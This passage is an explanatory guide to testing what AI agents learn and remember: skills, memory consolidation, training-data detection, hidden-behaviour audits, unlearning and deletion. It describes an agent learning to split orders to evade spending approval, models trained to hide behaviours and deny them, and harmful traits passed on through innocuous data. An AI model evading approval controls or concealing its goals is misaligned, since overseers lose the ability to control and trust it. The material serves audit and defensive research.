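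In 16 tasks the rate was at least 50%. The agent wrote 121 reflections on these tasks, and none named the object it was supposed to handle. In one task it had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The software had restated the correct task before every attempt.

Hard tasks might simply produce more repetition, so the researchers reran all 16 with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two on the first attempt, though it had needed seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The paper gives conflicting figures for how the agent did on those 14 with memory. One column lists how many attempts each task took to solve, from 2 to 14, but the total counts none as solved. If the column is right, memory may have helped with most of them, so the evidence of harm comes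 from two tasks.

Dixit and colleagues also had software pick out the failed actions and add them, with the task description, to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections naming the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. Without this help, GPT-4o mini named the correct object in every reflection and solved two. Naming the right object is a poor sign that the agent has understood its mistake.

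Specific feedback may prevent some bad lessons. The agent wrote repetitive reflections in 55 of 67 online shopping tasks, where it was told only whether it had passed or failed, but in only 4 of 23 programming tasks, where tests identified the error. An operator can calculate the repetition rate from ordinary logs and use it to decide which lessons to examine first.

### Changing one feature of a task

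A lesson can also depend on something that happened to be true when the agent learned it. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call this a false memory. One of their examples is a driving system that learned in the United States but has to drive in the United Kingdom. Another is an assistant that takes "X" to mean a mathematical symbol, even in a question about social media, because most of its past conversations were academic.

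Their method, FAME, keeps the memory fixed and changes the question. It compares the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it processes the text, just before it answers:

shift = average of [*h*(memory without example *i*, changed question) − *h*(memory without example *i*, question *i*)]

Here *h* is the hidden state, and the average covers all the examples in memory. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the change should matter. If it shouldn't, a shift beyond the normal range for that memory suggests a false memory. If it should, as when the conversation turns to social media, a shift that is too small also suggests a false memory.

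When FAME compared a false memory with a sound one, it scored the false one higher 76.2% to 96.7% of the time, depending on the kind of false memory, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Tran and colleagues, watching only the model's answers often misses the problem. But most companies that rent a model can't see its hidden states. They can still change one feature of a task and compare the agent's actions, as long as they try enough variations.

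### What agents write down, and what "dreaming" corrects

In its research on the components of agent memory, Anthropic compared the notes that different models wrote for themselves, including in the Pokémon Red test in which one model kept 413 memory files and another kept nine. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the research, the model with 413 files was Claude Sonnet 3.7. After about 10,000 steps, it had earned one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Claude Fable 5, with nine files, had earned four.

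Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time on them. During one stretch of 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly recorded plans, routes and rules that the screen didn't show. This comparison doesn't establish that fewer files are better, because Fable 5 is also a much newer and more capable model.

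A small memory can still contain doubtful lessons. Fable 5 once failed seven times in a row to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch. It changed the timing of its button presses, caught one immediately, and wrote a rule to do the same after three failures. Catches in the game depend heavily on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

Anthropic's database test, in which agents saw the correct solution after each question, gives some idea of how much unverified notes hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its memory with scattered, untested guesses about its mistakes and often didn't read its notes at all. When the researchers told it to read the notes first and test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. They gave both instructions together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from testing. Claude Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule along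 with its evidence for the rule, which an auditor can also check. Forcing Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit of having a memory.

Dreaming, the memory consolidation some agents do between sessions, can correct a note by comparing it with the original transcripts. In Pokémon Red, Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east. It noted that a landmark building on the west side was on the east, and concluded that it had already crossed. With this note, it fell back down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same memory folder. The process found the contradiction in the transcripts and rewrote the note, and Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city.

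This is one mistake in one game, and the transcripts contained the evidence needed to correct it. Dreaming couldn't correct the rule about Lyon this way, because nothing in the ten past orders contradicts it.

Consolidation can also introduce faults. In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms during consolidation and overwrote one another's work. A briefing based on the table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved after Claude changed the instructions so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word. Lin and colleagues also cite experiments in which consolidating valid experiences in a different order changed the agent's later behaviour. A company should therefore test the agent again after consolidation, even if each source is sound.

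Rules that the software loads at the start of each session deserve to be tested first, because a wrong one affects far more work than a wrong rule in a file the agent seldom opens. Dreaming can move a note into one of the files loaded at the start. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file.

### Bad skills that produce more bad skills

Agents often write new skills with their existing skills in the context, so one bad skill can influence many later ones. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. In one version the software accepted every new skill, and in the other only those that passed a series of tests.

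| Round | Skills when all were accepted | Tasks solved | Skills when tested first | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without testing, the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points between the third round and the fifth. Removing eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 of those points, and also removing the skills derived from them raised the total to 6.7. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two more, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the researchers removed the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

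These recoveries are small compared with the 95% intervals around the success rates, which were about 30 points wide, so chance could account for the difference between 1.7 and 6.7. Shang and colleagues also overstate the damage when they call it irreversible, because a company that had saved the skills from the third round could restore them. But to keep the good skills from later rounds, it would need to know which skills were in the context when the agent wrote each new one, and existing skill libraries generally don't record this.

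Shang and colleagues used software that first checks a skill's format, then runs 14 separate tasks with and without the skill. A model then reviews the skill for invented or contradictory advice. Finally, the software adds the skill to the working set only if the whole set performs better with it, because two skills that work well alone can conflict. Leaving out the trial runs lowered the final success rate from 72% to 62%, and leaving out the test of the whole set lowered it to 64%.

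The 72% comes from the tasks the agent had learned from. On 25 tasks that the researchers had kept separate, the tested skills raised success from 32% to 44%, a gain of 12 points over three basic hand-written skills. The gain on the familiar tasks was 26 points. Evaluating a skill on the tasks it was learned from can make it look much better than it is.

### Linking a skill to its evidence

A tester can judge a skill more easily if the software keeps links to the runs it was learned from. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that does this, made by Zep, which sells memory systems for agents. The product compiles records of tasks into numbered versions of a procedure. Each version cites its evidence and explains when to use the procedure, what to do and when to stop.

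Zep's system classifies the evidence for each outcome as "none", "self-reported" or "independent". If the purchasing agent says the boxes arrived, the evidence is self-reported. A receipt from the warehouse would be independent evidence. The system also groups attempts at the same kind of task and counts the groups instead of the individual runs, which should stop 20 retries of one order from counting as 20 separate successes. After an agent uses a skill, the system updates the skill's trust value and search ranking if it can verify the outcome.

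The links let an auditor check that the supporting runs happened and succeeded, but they can't establish that the skill will work elsewhere. The rule about Lyon could cite ten deliveries, each with a warehouse receipt, and still fail elsewhere.

When a skill works only in some situations, such as "Send box orders to Lyon", the operator can narrow its use instead of deleting it. *Skill-V* (2026) does this by revising the conditions under which a skill applies. But if the strategy itself is bad, as in a skill for avoiding the company's spending controls, the system keeps restricting the skill when it should remove it.

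### Lessons that make an agent less safe

An agent can learn unsafe behaviour from runs that all look successful. Suppose orders over €1,000 need a manager's approval, which usually takes a day. The agent discovers that two €600 orders go through immediately, and saves "Split large orders to avoid delays" as a skill. If it measures success by delivery time, every later use will seem to confirm the skill.

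*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) calls this kind of change "skill misevolution" and proposes a defence, SafeEvolve, that works with existing methods of learning skills. When the agent writes a skill, a model reads the skill and its history, including its origin, revisions and past results. The model gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but can't add new instructions. If this doesn't produce a valid version with a lower risk, the system quarantines the skill, and the quarantine can be reversed.

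SafeEvolve also ranks stored skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk. After a harmful outcome, it adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent had retrieved, and it retires a skill whose count or risk score passes a threshold. This rule could retire a harmless skill that the agent happened to retrieve alongside a dangerous one. It also requires someone or something to recognise the harm, so if nobody objects to the split orders, the skill's harm count stays at zero.

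The company therefore needs tests in which the right action is to refuse, wait or ask. It should run them before the agent starts learning and again after each batch of new skills. It should report the results separately from the success rate, because a skill that speeds up deliveries could raise that rate while making the agent less likely to ask for approval.

### An acceptance test for a new skill

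Before the agent uses a new skill in real work, the company should keep it out of the agent's context and take three steps.

1. Check the supporting runs. The tester opens the original records, confirms the outcomes from an independent source, and looks for similar runs that failed. She also notes what the runs had in common. For the Lyon rule, that includes the warehouse.
2. Test the skill outside its original setting. She changes one feature of the task at a time, having written down the correct action beforehand.
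3. Compare the agent with and without the skill on a fixed set of tasks that played no part in creating it.

The table gives some variations for the second step. They include changes that should make no difference, because without them an agent that asks about every order would pass.

| Change to the order | Correct action |
|---|---|
| 200 boxes instead of 500 | Send them to Lyon |
| A different supplier | Send them to Lyon |
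| The order is for Nantes | Send them to Nantes |
| Lyon is closed this week | Ask where to send them |
| The total is over €1,000 | Ask for approval and keep it as one order |

For the third step, the tester should keep the model, its settings and the available tools the same in both versions. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the memory store, and the tester should discard that copy afterwards. Otherwise the agent may save notes about the test and do better next time only because it has seen the answers.

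The comparison should cover the complete set of skills as well as the new one, because duplicate skills can hide each other's value, just as duplicate memories can. In an example from *R²Orch* (2026), removing either of two equivalent skills does not reduce the agent's performance, but removing both makes it fail every time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Small tests miss moderate declines. Suppose the agent completes 90% of tasks with its current skills, and the company wants to know if a new version has reduced this to 85%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent runs needed for each version is approximately

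*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. In this case,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The company needs about 680 runs of each version, or 1,360 in total. Larger falls are much easier to detect.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
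|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |

With only 50 runs per version, the company would have about a 12% chance of detecting the fall to 85%. Accepting any skill whose measured score doesn't drop is also unreliable on a small set of tasks. If each version ran 14 tasks once, a skill that lowered the true rate from 90% to 85% would still pass about 46% of the time.

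Suppose the company does all 1,360 runs. The old version succeeds in 612 of 680 (90%) and the new one in 585 of 680 (86%). The measured fall is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.4, so the new version is probably worse, but the decline could be trivial or serious. If the interval had run from a gain of 1 point to a fall of 6, the result wouldn't be statistically significant, but the company couldn't rule out a fall of 5 points. It should decide in advance how large a fall it can tolerate and accept the skill only if the interval excludes anything worse.

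The runs should cover many different tasks. Repeating one order 680 times would measure performance on that order very precisely and reveal little about the rest of the agent's work. The company can also save money by giving both versions the same tasks and counting those where the results differ. If 7% of tasks succeed only with the old version and 2% only with the new one, the fall is again 5 points, but about 280 tasks are enough:

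7.84 × (0.07 + 0.02) / 0.05² ≈ 280

The test can be this much smaller only if the two versions agree on most tasks. If their results are unrelated, the company still needs nearly 700 tasks. A pilot with a few dozen tasks shows roughly how often the versions disagree, so the company can set the size of the full test before running it.

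## Testing what has entered a model's weights

A skill is text, so a tester can read it, narrow it or delete it. But if a developer trains a model on the agent's work, what the model learns is stored in its weights, and a tester won't find it in any export of the memory store.

### When an agent's work reaches the weights

Personal data most often enters a model's weights through the provider's own training. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, though users can opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which examined the privacy policies of six US developers, found the same, and that some keep the data indefinitely. Policies only show what a provider may do, so Alice can't learn from them whether the provider trained on her message about the door code.

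Business services usually have stronger protections. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers personal accounts, including coding sessions, but excludes its business products and apps that other companies build on its models. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for up to five years. It won't use a deleted conversation in future training, but this promise doesn't cover models it has already trained.

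A company can also have a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own records. Developers often do this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a base model that stays fixed. There seem to be no good public figures on how many companies have models fine-tuned. But fine-tuning of this kind is done at the customer's request, so a company can ask whoever manages its agents whether they have been fine-tuned. It may not learn much about the method, since some providers keep it private. OpenAI, for example, sells fine-tuning but doesn't disclose the details of its procedure, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

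The third route, in which a model's weights change while it works, appears rare outside research. The commercial memory products described so far, including those that "dream", store what they learn as text.

### Why nobody can read an entry

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts each text better. One message changes a great many weights slightly, and later texts change the same weights again, so the weights contain no separate entry for that message that an auditor could look up.

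Models also have too little capacity to memorise most of their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by how much a trained model helps to compress a text. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so any compression had to come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of that size on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less about individual texts and relies more on general patterns.

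Estimates of capacity vary with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter in one adapter, which may be less than it could hold. Even the low estimates leave room for a short secret. A five-digit code takes 17 bits, so an adapter with 10 million parameters, at 2 bits each, would have room for more than a million codes.

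An auditor can test what entered a model's weights by checking whether the model reproduces a text, responds to a record as it does to data it was trained on, or has learned a marker that someone planted in the training data.

### Extraction

An extraction test checks whether the model can reproduce a text from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses passages of 100 tokens (word fragments).

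1. Split the passage into two halves of 50 tokens.
2. Give the model the first half and let it continue.
3. Compare the continuation with the real second half.
4. Repeat the test with similar passages that the model can't have seen, such as ones written after its training ended.

Without the last step, the auditor could mistake a correct guess for a memory. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of passages it had never seen. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been prediction. Correct guesses are much less likely with 50-token endings.

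The unseen passages also give the auditor a threshold. She scores each passage by how likely the model is to produce its ending, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect passage, *p* is 1%. The unseen passages must resemble the suspect one in source, length and format, or the comparison is invalid.

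*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The rate depends heavily on the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books but little of others. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long stretches of books from commercial models, two of which produced the text in response to a plain request.

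A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. A famous book may appear there many times, while Alice's message would probably appear once. If she still wants to try the test, she has to switch off the agent's memory first. Otherwise the agent may find 74200 in its memory store, and she couldn't tell from its answer whether the number is also in the weights.

Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would produce with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so nobody would ever see them in its output.

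### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The tester measures how much probability the model assigns to each token of the record. Because some texts are easy for any model to predict, she then subtracts the same measurement taken on a reference model that wasn't trained on the record. If the difference exceeds a threshold, she classifies the record as a member of the training data.

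Suppose a company suspects that a supplier trained a model on some of its 10,000 customer records. The company's test flags 20% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1% of the records were in the training data, the test would correctly flag 20 records and wrongly flag 99.

| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 20 |
| Other records | 9,900 | 99 |
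| Total | 10,000 | 119 |

Only 20 of the 119 flagged records are members, so a positive result is right about 17% of the time. False alarms outnumber correct results because non-members far outnumber members. If the company could reduce the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still catch 20% of members, about two thirds of its positive results would be right.

Tests on language models usually do worse than this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test one of the strongest methods fairly. On models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the method scored a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also found no correlation between a record's vulnerability to this test and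 its vulnerability to extraction, so an auditor can't use one test in place of the other.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on detecting whether a document was in a model's training data. They repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model served as an almost perfect reference, which no outside auditor would have. Even so, the test detected only 3.8% of the documents that had appeared once in training, at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the candidate documents had been in the training data, fewer than one in 100 positive results would be correct.

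Repetition made a large difference. The table gives the results for scientific papers, with only about 100 pairs behind most of the figures.

| Times the paper appeared in training | Papers caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Testing many documents together also works much better than testing one. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. To use this, a company could randomly hold back half of a set of similar documents before sharing the rest.

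The held-back half can't be replaced with just any documents the model hasn't seen. Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar ones. This shift was almost twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a near-copy of the record elsewhere in the data may cause a positive result.

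*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an accuser can't calculate the rate of false alarms without knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the disputed record. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out. Comparing the record with newer texts doesn't solve this, since they differ in subject and style. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing part of the data at random before anyone trains on it, which makes the rate of false alarms easy to calculate.

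### Planted markers

A canary is a unique random string that someone inserts into training data to find out later whether a model learned it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the standard method. Suppose a company is about to fine-tune a model on its agent's transcripts. It picks six digits at random and adds the sentence "The reference number is 482913". After training, it calculates how likely the model considers this sentence with each of the million possible numbers, and ranks them from most to least likely. Then

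exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

For six digits, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9.

| Rank of 482913 | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the random choice of digits. If the model never saw the canary, 482913 is no more likely to rank first than any other number. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a canary ranking *k*th or better is then at most *k* divided by the number of possible strings. The company doesn't need a reference model or have to know what else was in the training data. But it must choose the digits at random and keep them out of anything else the model might read.

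A canary with high exposure may still not appear in the output users see. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the canary 281265017 ranked first out of a billion possibilities, yet the model assigned the highest probability to 0 as the first digit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model writes out its canaries. It also compares the model with one fine-tuned without canaries, to check whether they affect how well the model does its job.

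Results from one model may not apply to another. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, during training on billions of word sequences. Very rare canaries left no sign of memorisation, and even one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. A small translation model, by contrast, fully memorised a canary after four insertions. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorise sensitive text less when the training set is larger, and that they can forget text that appears only early in training. A company's fine-tuning data is small and comes last in training, so the company should expect more memorisation than a provider would. It can insert some canaries once and others 4 or 16 times to find out how many repetitions lead to memorisation in its own set-up.

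Alice could plant a canary in her chats, but she couldn't calculate its rank because consumer apps don't show the probability the model assigns to each number. She could only wait for a new model, switch off memory and ask for the number. A correct answer would be strong evidence that her chats were used in training, but a wrong one would mean little, partly because the provider might have removed the number before training. Anthropic, for example, filters or obscures sensitive data.

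### Proving what a model trained on

These tests look for traces of particular texts. A developer could instead offer proof of everything the model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a Proof-of-Training-Data.

The proposal builds on an earlier method called proof-of-learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and checks that the result is close to the second. Repeating every stretch would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only a sample.

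Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so it can't search afterwards for one that makes a false record look right. The verifier also checks for the temporary improvement a model shows on data it has just seen. If the developer claims to have used a document between two checkpoints, the model should predict that document better at the second. Banaei and colleagues observed this improvement when their documents entered training. It faded to about a fifth of its peak after 12,000 to 16,000 further updates, so a verifier who sees only the finished model would miss much of the evidence.

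In the researchers' experiments, these methods caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. However, a verifier needs the checkpoints and the data, which developers may refuse to reveal for commercial reasons. She also has to allow for small differences when she repeats the training, and a single extra message like Alice's might change the weights by less than she allows.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep the weights and data private. However, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving a full training run as requiring too much computation to be practical for large models. The paper's system instead proves how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor chooses. For the operations it covers, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check a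 proof in under half a second. Such a proof can confirm a claim about performance, but it doesn't establish which data produced the model.

Adapters are a more realistic target for a full proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls them the natural starting point because the large base model stays fixed and only the adapter changes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system that proves an adapter's updates came from specified data. A company could ask for such a proof when it pays for fine-tuning, though it wouldn't cover what the base model had already learned.

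### When the training data looks harmless

Even a complete and honest copy of the training data may not reveal what a model learned from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers began to prefer owls too. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against about 12% for a comparison model. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student in this way.

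Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, the mechanism remains unclear and the traits tested were simple.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to adapters. The researchers used open models because they couldn't see how OpenAI had fine-tuned the GPT models in the original experiments. Even if they are right, the effect would still matter to companies, which often fine-tune with adapters.

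Suppose the purchasing agent has come to favour Northway, and the company fine-tunes a new copy of the same model on transcripts of the agent's work, leaving out any that mention a supplier. The new model might still pick up the preference from the remaining transcripts, though nobody has shown this for a preference of that kind. The company should therefore test which supplier the new model chooses, as well as reading the transcripts.

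### Searching for hidden goals and knowledge

That test is possible because the company knows what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know this has to search more widely. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches succeed. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

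With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine or alter the numbers inside the model were less effective overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

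Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool found it in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, which are closer to an agent's transcripts. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better. But a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right, if any, and would have to test them all.

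Some auditors use activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles can recover information that a model gained in fine-tuning, even when that information isn't in the prompt. But further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

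*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that denied having hidden goals. At a 2% false alarm rate, the oracle flagged 6% of one model's lies (18 of 282) and between 13% and 99% of the other seven models' lies. An auditor can't know in advance what share of a new model's lies the oracle would catch.

Oracles are hardest to use when the auditor has no candidate answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends checking the oracle's most confident answers first. In its tests, correct answers ranked above incorrect ones at least 66% of the time, so this order saves some work, but the auditor still has to check many wrong answers by hand.

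### What unlearning has achieved

If a test finds Alice's door code in a model, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the code. But a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

Most evidence that deletion methods work comes from tests in which the model stops answering direct questions about the deleted subject. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that a model can pass such tests and still reveal the information when someone rewords the question or asks it to play a role.

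A little more training can also bring the information back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites experiments by Deeb and Roger in which recovery rates exceeded 88%. This suggests the methods mostly hid the knowledge instead of removing it. A later round of ordinary fine-tuning might therefore restore what a provider claims to have erased.

Unlearning can do damage that the usual tests miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that these tests check whether the model still knows about distant subjects, while the harm tends to affect closely related ones. For example, if a provider made a model forget Carrow's confidential prices, the model might also get worse at comparing other suppliers' prices without any drop in its general test scores.

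A company that pays for unlearning should therefore ask for test results showing how the model answers reworded questions, how it answers after a short period of further training, and how well it performs on neighbouring subjects. Canaries make the first two results easier to judge. If the provider unlearns a canary along with the real record, the canary's exposure should fall to about that of a number the model never saw, and stay there after the further training.

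Fine-tuning with an adapter gives the company a better option, which is to discard the adapter, remove the record from the training data, and train a new adapter on the original base model. The new adapter can't have learned the record unless the record also appears elsewhere in the data or the base model had already learned it. The company must also delete the record from the agent's memory store, or the next round of fine-tuning could put it back into the weights.

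## Verifying that information has been deleted

By the time Alice asks her agent to forget her door code, 74200, the agent's memory store holds several copies of it, and an ordinary delete command erases only some of them. Deleting a record from a memory store should still be easier than removing knowledge from a model's weights, because software can find and erase a record.

### Where the code survives

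Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in the daily summary, the door-code fact and the profile entry. Each of these also has an embedding, which can reveal the code by itself. Ameur and colleagues compared each planted secret with 99 decoy sentences that differed only in the number and an invented word. After an ordinary deletion, they identified the true sentence from the embeddings left in the index for 26 of 35 secrets.

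The database keeps copies too. Many databases mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it, and all 35 secrets were still in the raw bytes of the files. The delete function in the memory system mem0 also makes a new copy by writing the old text into a history table.

Ameur and colleagues ran mem0 on six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories about each secret and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, so the agent would have seemed to have forgotten all three, but the secrets were still in the database files.

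| Copy of the code | After an ordinary deletion | What makes it unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's message | Gone from searches, but still in free space | Overwriting the space |
| Fact, summary and profile entry | Unchanged | Erasing every descendant of the message |
| Embeddings | Often only marked as deleted | Rebuilding the index and overwriting the old file |
| History table | May gain a copy | Clearing the table and overwriting its space |
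| Backups | Unchanged | Waiting until they expire, or destroying their encryption key |

A provider that promises to "forget" the code could therefore mean any of three things. It might only hide the code by telling the agent not to mention it. Logical deletion removes the record from the live store, but someone with the files may still be able to recover it. To make the code unreadable, the provider has to overwrite every copy, or encrypt the copies from the start and destroy the key.

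### How to test a deletion

A good test has five steps.

1. Confirm that the agent can recover the code. Otherwise, a later failure might only mean that it never could.
2. Delete the code using the product's own controls. The request should say "my door code" and leave out the number, because the agent may save the request.
3. Ask for the code in new sessions, with varied wording, and set tasks in which it would be useful.
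4. Examine what survives. Search the files, indexes, history tables and backups for 74200, then give a model the remaining related records and ask it for the code.
5. Put the same questions to an agent with the same history except that it never saw the code.

The last step distinguishes remembering from guessing. An agent would almost never guess the code, but if Alice had deleted the fact that she owns a cat, an agent that never knew it might often guess it. Alice can do the first three steps herself, but she usually needs the operator's help with the other two.

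Lin and colleagues express their requirement of verified forgetting as a formula. For every item in the test,

Pr(a probe exposes the item after deletion) ≤ ε

where a probe is a question or series of questions, drawn at random from a declared set. The evaluator must fix the limit ε before testing, along with the probes, the kind of access and the number of questions allowed. Otherwise a provider could choose a limit that its product happens to meet.

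If ε is 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 independent probes without a single exposure, as in the seeded-fact test.

The requirement limits the average exposure rate, so a system can pass even if one question always reveals the code. If that is one question in 200, the exposure rate is only 0.5%. The file search should therefore be a separate pass-or-fail test, which the system fails if the search finds one readable copy of 74200.

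### Comparing with an agent that never knew

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in this way using 200 invented user profiles. For each profile, one agent received a message containing a secret code, combined its records into a summary and deleted the message. Its twin received a harmless message instead. The researchers then asked each agent for the code once, in plain words.

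The agents that had seen the code repeated it exactly in 136 of 200 cases, and their twins, which had not seen it, never did. With new types of code and different wording, the counts were 128 and 0. The summary joined the records word for word, so it isn't surprising that the codes survived. The experiment measured how readily a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, would reveal them.

A second experiment left no complete copy of a code in anything the models could read. The memory held each code's three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them, so a search of the files for the complete code would have found nothing. Three models still rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set of profiles. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced a full code, but the models often repeated the other two parts.

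Deleting or rebuilding every summary based on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. This worked because the researchers had a complete record of what went into each summary, which many real systems lack.

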